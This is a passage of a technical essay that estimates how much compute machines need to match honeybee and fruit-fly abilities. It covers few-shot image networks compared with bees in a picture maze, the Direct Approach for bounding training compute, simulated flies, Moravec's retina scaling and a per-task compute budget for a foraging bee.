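FLOP/s = FLOP per image × images per choice ÷ seconds per choice

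Processing five images in five seconds with Lee and colleagues' network takes 1e9 FLOP/s. The classifier that compares the features adds almost nothing, because it uses only a handful of examples.

The guess that a bee takes five seconds to decide affects the two calculations in opposite ways. If a bee decides in one second, it uses a fifth as much compute in Shor's calculation and looks more efficient. In the behaviour-based calculation, the machine must also finish in one second, so the bound rises to 5e9 FLOP/s. The published account gives no decision times, but a video of bees in the maze would show them.

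The network also gets easier input than the bee. A programmer gives it five separate images, each centred and cropped to the right size. The bee has to find the pictures in its view while flying, and it sees the sample from much closer than the candidates.

### Networks that are no better than a bee

The network in the comparison scored 72%, while the bees' corrected score was about 55%. Shor chose this network because it had the lowest accuracy on a public list of results in December 2020. She noted in March 2021 that some newer entries were closer to the bees, but did not redo the analysis. However, Lee and colleagues' table comparing their network with earlier work includes three much smaller networks that score 55.0%, 55.5% and 58.9% on the same test. These match the bees' score more closely and need much less compute.

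The simplest of the three is the prototypical network, which scored 55.5%. It compares a new image's features with those of each labelled example and picks the nearest. When a class has several examples, it uses their average, or prototype. According to Bertinetto and colleagues, the network has four convolutional layers with 64 filters each. The image's height and width halve after every layer, and processing one image takes 14.2 million multiply-accumulates, or 2.8e7 FLOP. A choice among four pictures takes 1.4e8 FLOP, or 2.8e7 FLOP/s over five seconds. The network has about 112,000 weights and fits in 450 kilobytes.

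Shor's estimate of 2e7 FLOP was about 50 times too low for the larger network she chose, but by coincidence it is close to this figure for a network that matches the bees more closely.

| Network and images counted | Network, FLOP | Bee, FLOP (from neurons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12, Shor's estimate, one image | 2e7 | 2e10 | 1,000 |
| ResNet-12, recounted, one image | 1.0e9 | 2e10 | 20 |
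| ResNet-12, recounted, five images | 5.1e9 | 2e10 | 4 |
| Four layers of 64 filters, one image | 2.8e7 | 2e10 | 700 |
| Four layers of 64 filters, five images | 1.4e8 | 2e10 | 140 |

The last row is the fairest comparison of the five. It still depends on the neuron count, but the small network's 1.4e8 FLOP is below even the low estimate of 3e8 for the bee, which is somewhat better evidence that the network needs less compute than the bee. That evidence disappears if the bee takes only a second or two to decide, or uses only a small part of its mushroom bodies.

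More recent work shows that a small network's accuracy depends a lot on how it is trained. Malo, Falcão and Najman (2026), in *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification*, retrained the four-layer prototypical network in several ways. Its score on tests with five options and one example of each rose from 56.7% when it trained on such tests to 64.2% when it trained on harder tests with 20 options, with no change in the compute needed to run it. Bertinetto and colleagues had earlier got 62.3% from four layers of the same width by changing the classifier on top. A network this small can therefore comfortably match the bees' score, with some margin in case the bees' pictures are harder.

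Malo and colleagues also designed a new network, Sum12, which passes each image through seven parallel branches with filters of different sizes. It is almost as accurate as the ResNet-12 and uses less than a third of the compute. A second version, whose larger filters have gaps between the pixels they cover, uses about a ninth of the ResNet-12's compute. Based on a recount of the layers, the published "FLOPs" for both versions appear to be multiply-accumulates, so the table doubles them.

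| Network | Correct, one example, five options | Stored weights | FLOP per choice (five images) | FLOP/s over five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12 (Lee and colleagues) | 72.0% | 12.4 million | 5.1e9 | 1.0e9 |
| Sum12 (Malo and colleagues) | 71.9% | 1.9 million | 1.5e9 | 2.9e8 |
| Sum12 with spread-out filters | 71.3% | 742,000 | 5.6e8 | 1.1e8 |
| Four layers of 64 filters | 55.5% to 64.2% | 112,000 | 1.4e8 | 2.8e7 |

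One commenter on Shor's post had predicted savings like these. He pointed out that engineers can often cut a network's computation by an order of magnitude with little loss of accuracy, for example by storing its numbers in eight bits or dropping connections whose weights are close to zero. (Eight-bit arithmetic makes each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations, so it would not change the figures in the table.)

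Matching the images to the bees' eyesight would lower the bound again, because the four-layer network would need 1.1e7 FLOP for each image of 20 by 20 pixels. Its accuracy would probably fall too, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. If the network had to search the whole view of one eye for the pictures, it would process about 10,000 pixels at a time, which takes roughly 2.8e8 FLOP. At one view a second, that is ten times the bound for ready-cropped images.

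None of this requires much hardware. *PEFSL* (2024) describes a few-shot network on a small programmable chip that processes an image in 30 milliseconds, so processing a sample and four candidates would take 0.15 seconds. However, when Malo and colleagues put a compressed version of Sum12 on a microcontroller, its output bore little resemblance to the original program's, and they do not yet claim that it can classify anything.

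### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Shor's post that the comparison was unfair to bees because a system built for a single task has an advantage. He gave three versions of this argument and guessed that together they changed the conclusion by a factor of about 50.

He first argued that bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, while the network needs only the features that help it classify. Shor agreed. In her post, she called the bee's wide range of abilities probably the biggest bias in the comparison and said she didn't know how to correct for it. This is a serious problem for the ratio, because the bee's side includes brain tissue that may have nothing to do with the task. It is less serious for the behaviour-based bound, which covers only classification, but the compute for movement and depth then has to be estimated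 from other models.

The second was that bees are probably more general even as classifiers. Shah suspected that the networks would fail on very different kinds of image, such as stylised drawings, and that bees would not. Another commenter doubted this, recalling that bees had seemed narrow and bad at abstract shapes. Shor agreed with Shah, citing the symmetry experiments, in which bees did well with abstract figures.

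Results on a harder benchmark, FC100, support Shah's view of the networks. FC100 uses the same hundred kinds of object as CIFAR-FS, but its training and test classes come from different broad groups. Lee and colleagues report that their network's accuracy falls from 72.0% on CIFAR-FS to 41.1% on FC100, where guessing would give 20%. The four-layer prototypical network falls from 55.5% to 35.3%, and Sum12 did no better than 29.2%. Part of the fall is probably because the test classes come from only four groups and so resemble each other more. Still, these networks clearly depend on having trained with similar objects. The bees coped with new pictures and the loss of colour, but they had only four categories, two of them flowers, so we can infer little from their test about how far their ability extends.

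In Shah's third version, a bee may recognise the right picture 90% of the time but land on it only 60% of the time, because it is sometimes motivated to do something else. The scores of two bees that the experimenters listed separately make this more plausible. In the category test with entirely new pictures, one was right on 26 of 34 choices (76%) and the other on 29 of 34 (85%). They may have been unusually good bees, but some bees evidently did much better than the 60% average.

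This objection affects the behaviour-based bound most. To match the average bee, a machine needs to score only about 55% on the five-option test, and four small layers are enough for that. If it must instead match a bee trying its best, and such a bee would score 90% with four options, the machine needs 87% to 89% with five. None of the networks in the table comes close. The best score *Rethinking Generalization* lists for one example per class is 77.8%, from a network with 29 million weights. Shor mentions models that reached about 90% on CIFAR-FS but gives no figures for their compute, so there is no bound for that level of ability yet.

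Shah's factor of 50 would reduce Shor's ratio of 1,000 to 20. He meant it as a rough guess about how her result should carry over to the human brain and future AI systems, not as a measurement of bees. Applying it mechanically to the recounted figures would be a mistake. It would reduce the ResNet-12's ratio from 20 to 0.4, making the network less efficient than the bee.

Another commenter objected that the comparison leaves out training, which uses most of a network's compute. Lee and colleagues report training on CIFAR-FS for 60 rounds of 1,000 small tests, with 55 images in each test. If a training step takes three times as much compute as running the network, the total is about 1e16 FLOP. The finished network would use as much if it made a choice every five seconds for 115 days. The bees had about 80 rewarded visits before their first test, but evolution had already prepared their brains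 for seeing.

A small experiment could remove much of the uncertainty on the machine-learning side. The bees' test used only 16 colour pictures, in four sets of four. Researchers could shrink the pictures to 20 by 20 pixels, give the four-layer network the same combinations of sample and candidates, and see whether it gets 60% right. If it doesn't, they could try the larger networks available, and the smallest one that succeeds would give an upper bound on the compute needed for the bees' task.

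## Bounding training compute by imitating recorded behaviour

When a network passes a test given to bees, its developers can add up the compute they used to train it. If no network has matched an ability, researchers have to extrapolate from models that fall short. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to do this for human writing, now known as the Direct Approach. A developer trains models of increasing size to predict text and measures how the prediction error falls as training compute grows. The developer then extrapolates to the amount of compute at which an expert would need a very long sample to tell the model's writing from a person's. The method assumes that a model is competent if nobody can tell its writing from a competent writer's.

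Barnett and Besiroglu offered this method as an alternative to brain-based estimates such as Cotra's, whose range for training compute covers more than 20 powers of ten. The method needs no neuron counts. In theory, it works for any task in which a model produces its output step by step, such as reproducing an insect's movements frame by frame from recordings. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for an insect, so the insect examples below apply the method with invented numbers where there are no measurements.

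### How a judge tells a model from a fly

Suppose a fly that reaches a fork turns left half the time, while a model of the fly turns left 60% of the time. A judge who knows both probabilities watches a series of turns and has to decide whether the fly or the model made them. A left turn is 1.2 times as likely from the model, and a right turn is 1.25 times as likely from the fly. The judge multiplies these ratios together or, equivalently, adds up their logarithms. If the fly made the turns, the total moves towards the correct verdict by an average of

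0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.020

per turn. If the judge wants odds of 10 to 1 before deciding, the total has to reach ln 10, or 2.3, which takes about 113 turns.

The figure of 0.020 is also the model's reducible loss. A model's loss, L, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to whatever the fly did next. Here L is 0.714. A perfect model would still have a loss of 0.693, because nobody can predict a truly random turn. This unavoidable part is the fly's entropy, H. (The unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.) The difference between L and H is the evidence the judge gains from each step, so the average number of steps is

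n = B/(L − H)

where B is the logarithm of the odds the judge demands. Halving the reducible loss doubles n. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, derives the same formula and points out that the judge's total moves like a random walk with a drift, so a particular verdict may come much earlier or later than the average. Allowing for occasional wrong verdicts, as Barnett and Besiroglu do, lowers n by about a fifth at odds of 10 to 1.

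### From prediction error to compute

In many kinds of model, reducible loss falls as a power of training compute, C:

L − H = A × C^(−a)

The constants A and a come from fitting a curve to models of different sizes. Setting L − H equal to B/n and solving for C gives

C = (A × n/B)^(1/a)

For text, Barnett and Besiroglu used a law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published in 2022. According to Liu, its exponent a is 0.154 if the developer divides compute between model size and data in the best way. A hundred times as much compute then only doubles the length of text that passes. (Barnett and Besiroglu call the relationship between compute and length linear, but only the logarithms have a linear relationship.)

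As an invented insect example, take a model that has a reducible loss of 0.1 after 1e12 FLOP of training, with 30 steps a second. An ideal judge would identify it after about 23 steps, in less than a second. To last a minute, or 1,800 steps, the model needs a reducible loss of 2.3/1,800, or 0.00128, which is 78 times lower. So

C = 1e12 × 78^(1/a)

If a is 0.2, the factor is 78 to the fifth power, about 3 billion, and the estimate is 3e21 FLOP. If a is 0.4, the factor is 54,000 and the estimate is 5e16 FLOP. With the exponent for text, the estimate would be 2e24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute that Liu gives for training GPT-4. Nobody has measured the exponent for any insect. A small exponent also magnifies every other error. If the starting loss were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the estimate would be 32 times as high for a = 0.2 and nearly six times as high for a = 0.4.

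The estimator also has to decide how long the model must pass for the real animal. Barnett and Besiroglu reason that if an expert needs 250 moves to identify a chess program, the program is hard to identify in any single game, because nearly all games are shorter. For a bee, the sample should be long enough to include the ability in question. The honeybee specification includes a flight of 1 km out and back, which takes six minutes, and learning a new pattern in 20 to 30 visits. Assuming one minute per visit, 25 visits take 25 minutes. The table still uses the invented starting point and an ideal judge.

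| What the sample has to include | Steps | FLOP if a = 0.2 | FLOP if a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute of movement | 1,800 | 3e21 | 5e16 |
| A flight out and back | 10,800 | 2e25 | 5e18 |
| Learning a new pattern | 45,000 | 3e28 | 2e20 |

The scaling law is open to doubt. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, notes that the law for text has four adjustable constants besides H, which may be enough to fit past results without predicting new ones. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the law would continue to hold. The research group Convergence Analysis reports that Barnett and Besiroglu's institute found inconsistencies in DeepMind's data when it tried to reproduce the law in 2024.

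### How good the judge should be

No human judge knows the exact probabilities for a person and a model, so people need longer samples than an ideal judge would. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a "slowdown" factor that multiplies n. Their institute, Epoch AI, polled its staff and settled on a median of 53, with an 85% chance that the factor is below 290. Liu got a much lower figure from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was human. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens (words or parts of words). If the text law holds and the chatbots were about as good as GPT-4, this implies a slowdown of 5 to 14.

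This choice greatly affects the estimate. In the one-minute example, a slowdown of 53 reduces the estimate from 3e21 to 7e12 FLOP if a is 0.2, and from 5e16 to 3e12 FLOP if a is 0.4. Nearly all the training in the example becomes unnecessary because the judge is slow to notice mistakes, even though the model is no better at behaving like a fly. Convergence Analysis varied the slowdown and the required length within ranges it found plausible, and got very different forecasts for human-level AI.

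Sempere objected that judges who knew about their slowdown could correct for it, and suggested that people also mistake some evidence for a conclusion as evidence against it. For insects, a program trained to distinguish real recordings from simulated ones would be a better judge than a person, because few people know how a fly should walk and researchers could measure how many frames the program needs.

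### Generative models of fruit-fly movement

The closest data to what is needed comes from *Learning recurrent representations for hierarchical behavior modeling* (Eyjolfsdottir, Branson and colleagues, 2016). One of its recordings shows ten male and ten female fruit flies moving around in a dish, and totals 600,000 frames when each fly is counted separately. The paper's network receives a fly's current movement and a simplified view of its surroundings, with 72 sectors for other flies and 72 for the walls. It then predicts eight variables describing the fly's next movement, giving a probability to each of 51 ranges per variable. To simulate a fly, the program draws a movement from these probabilities, updates the view and repeats.

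The network has four recurrent cells of 100 units each, which carry information from one frame to the next. Based on its layout, it should have about 330,000 weights and use 650,000 FLOP per frame, or 2e7 FLOP/s at 30 frames a second. Training on all the frames once would take about 1.2e12 FLOP if training on a frame takes three times as much compute as running the network on it. The invented example therefore starts from a realistic amount of compute for a small model.

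Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues report the total loss for several predictors on flies that the network had not trained on. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 8 × ln 51, or 31.5, nats per frame, so the totals must cover about 3,790 frames.

| Predictor | Total loss | Loss per frame (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 119,212 | 31.5 |
| Average distribution in the training data | 75,312 | 19.9 |
| Their network without memory | 74,524 | 19.7 |
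| Previous movement, smoothed | 72,256 | 19.1 |
| Standard recurrent network | 57,917 | 15.28 |
| Their full network | 57,798 | 15.25 |

Without memory, the network predicts hardly better than the average distribution. To use the Direct Approach, we also need the fly's entropy, which nobody knows. It can't be higher than the best predictor's loss, so it is at most about 15.25 nats per frame. If the small difference between the last two rows is not due to chance, the standard recurrent network therefore has a reducible loss of at least 0.03, and an ideal judge would need at most about 73 frames, or two and a half seconds, to tell it from a fly. We can't set such a limit for the full network, because its reducible loss could be 0.01 or 5.

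Measuring the entropy precisely enough would be hard. The one-minute example allows a reducible loss of 0.00128, about one part in 12,000 of the total loss in that example, so the estimator would have to infer the entropy from the shape of the scaling curve. Estimates differ even for English, which researchers have studied much more. Liu finds that most are around 0.8 bits per character, while the DeepMind law implies 0.54. This gap is about six times the reducible loss he calculates for GPT-4, though the estimates come from different texts.

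The network's design may also limit how closely it can match a fly. It predicts the eight movement variables separately, so it can't represent any tendency of, say, a fly's wings to move together in the same frame. If there is such a tendency, some reducible loss will remain however long the network trains. *Imitation Learning of Factored Multi-agent Reactive Models* (2019) used recordings of pairs of flies to train a different kind of model, whose internal state can also change at random, which is arguably closer to how an animal works.

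The simulated flies look fairly realistic. They avoid the walls and each other, although the simulation doesn't stop them from walking through either. They are also attracted to other flies and occasionally behave as if courting. The network developed an internal state that separated males from females without being given the flies' sex. But Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues judged the realism by eye and did not measure how many frames a judge would need to tell simulated flies from real ones.

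Researchers could get a first estimate of the exponent by training the same network at five or six sizes on different amounts of recording, but a useful extrapolation would need more data. In the scaling law for text, the best amount of data grows roughly as the square root of compute. If the same is true for fly behaviour, going from 1e12 to 3e21 FLOP takes 54,000 times as much data, or about 34 fly-years of recording. Filming 20 flies in a dish would produce that in less than two years. Going to 5e16 FLOP would take only about 54 fly-days.

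### Simulated flies with bodies

A model like this moves a shape around a dish and does not have to coordinate legs or stay airborne. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, simulated animals that learn by exploration alone can develop complex movements, but these may look unnatural. Several groups have therefore trained simulated flies, mice and rats on recorded movements.

In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fruit fly with 67 body parts, based on microscope images of a real one. One network learned to control walking and another to control flight. Training rewarded both networks for keeping the simulated body close to a real fly's path, and also rewarded the walking network for moving the legs as the real fly did.

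The compute in the table is calculated from the layer sizes of the two networks, as listed in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The training figures are based on the assumption that each simulation step is one decision and each network update used 256 examples. The physics figures are the published processor time multiplied by roughly the top speed of one processor core (4e10 FLOP/s), so they are probably too high.

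| | Walking | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | About 80 minutes | About 53 seconds |
| Hidden layers | 4 of 512 units | 3 of 256 units |
| Inputs and outputs | 741 and 59 | 104 and 12 |
| Multiply-accumulates per decision | 1,196,032 | 160,768 |
| Decisions per second | 500 | 5,000 |
| **Running compute, FLOP/s** | 1.2e9 | 1.6e9 |
| Simulation steps in training | 1e9 | 1e8 |
| Network updates | 1e8 | 1e7 |
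| Training the network, FLOP | 2e17 | 2e15 |
| Simulating the body, FLOP | Up to 2e17 | Up to 4e15 |

Training also used a second network, the critic, which predicts future rewards and isn't needed once training ends. Including the critic, training took roughly 1e18 FLOP for walking and 1e16 for flight. The flight network is smaller than the walking network but takes more compute to run, because it makes ten times as many decisions per second, about 23 per wing-beat. A controller that made fewer decisions might fly just as well.

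On flights held back from training, the simulated fly had median errors of at most 0.25 millimetres in position and 5 degrees in orientation. In walking, its median orientation error was 4 degrees, and it kept about as many feet on the ground as real flies did at each speed. The article gives the median position error for walking as 0.4 centimetres. This may be a mistake for 0.4 millimetres, since 0.4 centimetres is longer than the fly's 0.3-centimetre body and hard to reconcile with the other results. Vaxenburg and colleagues also trained a network to steer the flight controller by sight, and the simulated fly flew along a winding trench without hitting the walls.

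These tasks are easier than a real fly's in two ways. The controllers follow steering commands taken from the recorded path, so they determine how to move but not where to go. The flight controller also starts from a stored wing-beat, copied from a hovering fly, and learns only small corrections to it. A real fly has to produce the whole wing-beat, though that may not take much more computation.

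Jin and colleagues replaced the ordinary network with one wired according to a map of a fruit fly's brain. They trained it first to imitate the existing controllers and then by trial and error. In the hardest walking test, a sharp turn, its direction error was 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.9 for an ordinary network with more weights and the same training. The design can't provide a behaviour-based estimate because it uses a brain map, and it needs more computation per step than the ordinary network. But the result shows that the error left after training depends on the network's design, so an exponent measured with one design may not apply to another.

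### When the copy acts for itself

Prediction loss measures how well a model predicts a real fly's next movement from what the fly has just done. Once a model controls its own movements, it has to continue from its own previous movements. Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues explain that training by imitation covers only the situations the demonstrators encountered, so a mistake can put the model in a situation that was not in its training data. If a simulated bee makes a fatal mistake on one step in a thousand, only 17% of its flights will last 1,800 steps.

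The formula for n can understate the effect of such mistakes, because it averages over records made by the fly. Suppose a model copies the fly perfectly except on 1% of steps, when it makes a movement no fly ever makes. Its reducible loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so by the formula a judge needs about 230 steps to tell it from the fly. But when the model is acting, the judge can identify it at the first impossible movement, which comes after 100 steps on average. If the judge requires odds of 99 to 1, the formula gives about 460 steps, while the true average is still 100. Sempere made a similar objection about models whose output is nearly perfect apart from rare, obvious errors, such as badly drawn hands.

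Vaxenburg and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training their networks in a simulated body, where the networks' errors affected what happened next. This is also why training took up to a billion steps. The training rewarded staying close to a recorded path, so it produced no prediction loss to put into the formula. The best imitations of flies therefore give a figure for training compute but no scaling law of the kind the Direct Approach needs.

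### Skills that the recordings miss

A model trained by imitation can learn only what is in the recordings. The walking data consist of about 16,000 pieces averaging 0.3 seconds, and Vaxenburg and colleagues left out frames in which another fly was within a body length. The flight data consist of 272 pieces averaging 0.2 seconds, half of them mirror images of the other half. The pieces in both sets are too short to show the slow changes in behaviour, lasting minutes, that Alba, Berman and colleagues found in fruit flies.

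Longer recordings would help, but rare skills have little effect on the average loss. Suppose a bee needs a certain escape manoeuvre once in 100,000 steps, and the model gives the right movement a probability of one in a million. This adds 13.8 nats to the loss each time, or 0.00014 nats per step on average, which is only about a tenth of the reducible loss that the one-minute example allows. The model could therefore pass the test even if it would almost always fail to escape a spider. A judge who could set up situations, as Howard and Zhang did with their mazes, would find such gaps much faster than one who only watched.

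Individual differences are another difficulty. Real flies differ in how much they favour left or right turns, but the derivation treats the animal as ergodic, meaning that a long enough record of one individual represents them all. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares the turning biases of simulated and real flies. Its agents choose one of seven actions, such as turning or grooming, every 100 milliseconds, and the simulation fills in the leg movements from recordings of real flies. One training method, which rewards an agent for developing skills that are easy to tell apart, produced turning biases that covered more of the variation between real flies than the other methods. A model of the average fly would fail a long test because it lacks any such bias, although a fly without one might survive just as well.

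### Indistinguishable is stricter than competent

That case illustrates the opposite problem, a test that competent models fail. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that a program can be very good at Go and still play in a way that nobody would mistake for a human's. Similarly, the simulated fly followed the flight paths accurately but could be told apart from real flies by its wing-beat frequency. Real flies changed their frequency by up to 40 beats a second during manoeuvres, while the simulated one changed it by 10 at most. Its designers had limited the frequency to a 10% range around 218 beats a second, so further training could not have removed the difference.

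Epoch AI therefore calls the result a soft upper bound, since someone may find a way to automate the same work with less compute than copying people takes. In its forecasts, it adjusts the compute estimates to give more weight to lower values. For insects, whoever makes the estimate can reduce the problem by choosing what the judge sees. A judge who saw only the 40 unrewarded choices that each of Howard's bees made, and none of its movements, would allow a reducible loss of 0.058 per choice, 45 times the loss allowed per frame in the one-minute example. The model would no longer have to reproduce how a bee cleans its antennae, but the judge would not learn whether the model can fly.

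### Evolution, lifetime learning and training

Even a reliable training figure would be hard to compare with anything in an insect. The walking controller's billion steps amount to 23 days of simulated practice, and the flight controller's 100 million steps to five and a half hours. A young fly doesn't need 23 days of practice before it can walk, so training these controllers corresponds mostly to evolution. Learning which flowers contain nectar counts towards running compute instead, so a finished model would have to do it while performing the task. The sample in the earlier example therefore had to be long enough to include this learning.

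Khan and Venkatesan summarise two arguments about what an animal inherits in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*. Anthony Zador argues that brains start with innate structure, a compressed form of what evolution has learned. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that a genome is far too small to list every connection in a complex brain, so it must contain rules for growing one. A honeybee's genome has about 2.3e8 letters of two bits each, or less than 60 megabytes. The simulated fly's two controllers take up about 5 megabytes, so programs of that size could fit in a genome. However, we can't infer from the genome's size how much computation it took to find those programs.

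The estimate depends heavily on whether training is compared to one insect's life or to its evolution, as some illustrative round numbers show. At 1e9 FLOP/s, roughly the rate of the simulated fly's controllers, six weeks of adult life come to 4e15 FLOP. If a million insects lived in each of 100 million generations, their lives would total 4e29 FLOP. The lifetime figure is too low for producing an insect's skills because it leaves out everything innate. The evolutionary figure is probably far too high for an engineer, since each life provides natural selection with little information beyond the number of offspring, while a training program can correct a network after every movement.

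Imitation corresponds to neither evolution nor learning within a lifetime. The recordings show movements that evolution has already found, so a model can copy them without repeating the search. Imitation could therefore take far less compute than evolution, even though the simulated fly needed more to learn to walk than the 4e15 FLOP of the lifetime example. Without insects to record, an engineer building a machine with insect-like skills would have to do more of the search, and the Direct Approach doesn't bound the compute for that.

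## From single tasks to the whole insect

Researchers have built working models of only a handful of honeybee behaviours, so estimating the compute for the whole insect requires extrapolating from a few tasks. The oldest method is to work out the compute for one part of a brain and scale it by the amount of tissue. Other methods are to add up the compute for each task, or to find a single machine that does several tasks and see how much larger it has to be than a machine that does only one.

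### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the human retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, counts about a million fibres in the optic nerve, each of which signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

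1e6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1e9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). One of these instructions does roughly as much work as one FLOP. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 1e14 instructions per second. Divided among 100 billion neurons, that is 1,000 per second for each.

At this rate a housefly with 100,000 neurons needs 100 MIPS, the figure Moravec (1998) gave in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. His other ratings for insects vary widely. He equated insect brainpower with 1 MIPS in *Power and Presence* (1998) and gave "middling insects" 10 MIPS in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). In *Robots, After All* (2003), he rated PCs, which then commonly ran at 1,000 MIPS, as just a match for an insect's nervous system.

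Insects differ a lot in neuron count. According to the review *Arthropod spatial cognition*, the smallest wasps and beetles have brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer and can still fly, mate and search for hosts, while a cockroach has about 1.2 million neurons. The housefly has 340,000, which would raise its rating to 340 MIPS. But the ratings also depend on whether the estimator scales by neuron count or by brain weight. Moravec allowed 50,000 MIPS per gram of nerve tissue, in what he called a "risky extrapolation". A honeybee's brain weighs about 0.001 grams, according to *Imaging Live Bee Brains using Minimally-Invasive Diagnostic Radioentomology*, so its rating is 50 MIPS by weight, compared with 1,000 MIPS by neuron count.

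The two results differ by a factor of 20 because a bee brain has about a million neurons per milligram, while on Moravec's numbers a human brain has fewer than 70,000 per milligram. Small fish are more like bees. Moravec compared insects to a guppy with a 10-milligram brain, but *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number* reports guppy brains of 4 to 6 milligrams containing 3 to 6 million neurons. *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling* (Barrett and Godfrey, 2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied how tissue volume relates to cell number in insects, so nobody can convert one to the other with much confidence.

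Moravec based the animals' positions on his chart *AI's Sudden Boil* on the retina comparison, according to its caption, although he described his ratings as the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic each animal's behaviour. Only the first step, estimating the compute needed to detect edges and movement, concerns what part of a nervous system does. The second step depends on weight, volume or neuron count, so two brains of the same size get the same rating whatever the animals can do.

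Moravec compared the behaviour of robots and insects informally. Robots with 10 MIPS could only just track a few hand-picked landmarks, and a shifted bar code confused them, which reminded him of moths trapped by streetlights. But this similarity doesn't show that the robots could do what a moth does.

### Carlsmith's three doubts

Carlsmith examined this functional method in 2020 and gave it less weight than counting neurons and synapses, for three reasons.

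Carlsmith was unsure how much compute it takes to do everything the retina does. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to the light level and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. He looked at two artificial networks trained to predict the retina's output. One needs about 1e13 FLOP/s when scaled up to a million fibres and the other 1e14, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. He suspected that both were larger than necessary, since image classifiers that process larger images run on about 1e10 FLOP/s.

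He also doubted that anyone knows what a given brain region is for. In mice, activity in the primary visual cortex also reflects how the animal is moving. In one study of monkeys, the image shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of 307 neurons. Some estimators nevertheless start from the primary visual cortex instead of the retina, and assume that an image classifier does the same job as this region.

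The choice of classifier matters even more. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* uses one that needs 2.6e12 FLOP per image and assumes it runs ten times a second. Scaling up by neuron count gives 8e15 FLOP/s for the human brain. With the classifier Carlsmith used, which needs 1e9 FLOP per image, the same calculation gives 3e12 FLOP/s. The essay acknowledges that image classification is a poor match for the visual cortex anyway, because the cortex handles much finer images, combines separate glimpses and follows changes over time.

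Finally, the retina may not be typical of the brain. It learns less, and its neurons have fewer connections and feedback loops. Carlsmith acknowledged that these differences don't clearly mean other tissue needs more compute, and Moravec argued that evolution packed computation more densely into the retina than elsewhere.

A bee's whole brain is smaller than a human retina, so the calculation scales down from the retina to the bee. The table applies all three retina figures to a brain of 0.001 grams and a million neurons. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, but Carlsmith also cites an estimate of 0.4 grams.

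| Compute for the human retina | Bee, if the retina weighs 0.4 g | Bee, if it weighs 0.02 g | Bee, by neuron count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e9 (Moravec) | 2.5e6 | 5e7 | 1e7 |
| 1e13 (first network) | 2.5e10 | 5e11 | 1e11 |
| 1e14 (second network) | 2.5e11 | 5e12 | 1e12 |

The results differ by up to a factor of two million. They include a third answer for Moravec's neuron scaling, 10 MIPS instead of 1,000 MIPS, because the retina has 100 million neurons and so uses only 10 instructions per second per neuron. The higher rate of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron comes from scaling to the whole brain by size, then dividing by its number of neurons.

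For insects, Moravec's first step is more useful without the second. If a bee detects edges and movement 100 times a second at each of its 10,000 facets, and each detection takes 100 instructions, the task takes 1e8 instructions per second. This calculation needs no data about the bee's brain, but it gives the compute for only one task rather than for the whole animal.

### A budget for a foraging bee

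The other approach is to add up the compute for each task in the honeybee specification. This works for upper bounds, because a machine with a separate program for each task can do all of them, provided something decides which programs to run. But a sum of lower bounds may be too high, because several tasks may share a calculation. For example, the million operations a second needed to read the eyes' signals count only once, however many tasks use those signals.

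The low values in the budget are the smallest figures from working models, even where a programmer gave the model some help. The high values include more of what the modellers left out.

| Part of the competence | Low, FLOP/s | High, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling flight | 1e7 | 1.6e9 |
| Walking, including the dance | 1e7 | 1.2e9 |
| Measuring movement by sight | 2e7 | 1.6e8 |
| Recognising and comparing flowers | 2.8e7 | 1.0e10 |
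| Learning flowers and smells | 1e7 | 1e8 |
| Path integration | 5e3 | 2e6 |
| Finding the way by sight | 2.6e7 | 2e8 |
| Learning the surroundings | 4e6 | 8e9 |
| Choosing what to do next | No model | No model |
| **Sum** | **1.1e8** | **2.1e10** |

For flight, the low value comes from the Bee-Nav drone's controller and the high value from the simulated fruit fly's controller. For walking, the high value comes from the simulated fly's walking controller, and the low value is based on the assumption that walking needs no more compute than the drone's flight. Measuring movement takes 2e7 FLOP/s at the resolution of the drone's sensor and 1.6e8 FLOP/s for an eye with 10,000 facets.

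For flowers, the low estimate uses the four-layer network that matched the bees in the picture maze, processing five pre-cropped pictures in five seconds. The high estimate assumes the larger ResNet-12 processes the bee's entire view, about 10,000 pixels, once a second. Learning flowers and smells takes a mushroom-body circuit of 5,000 Kenyon cells, updated 100 or 1,000 times a second. No one has shown that such a circuit can handle the smells a bee encounters outdoors.

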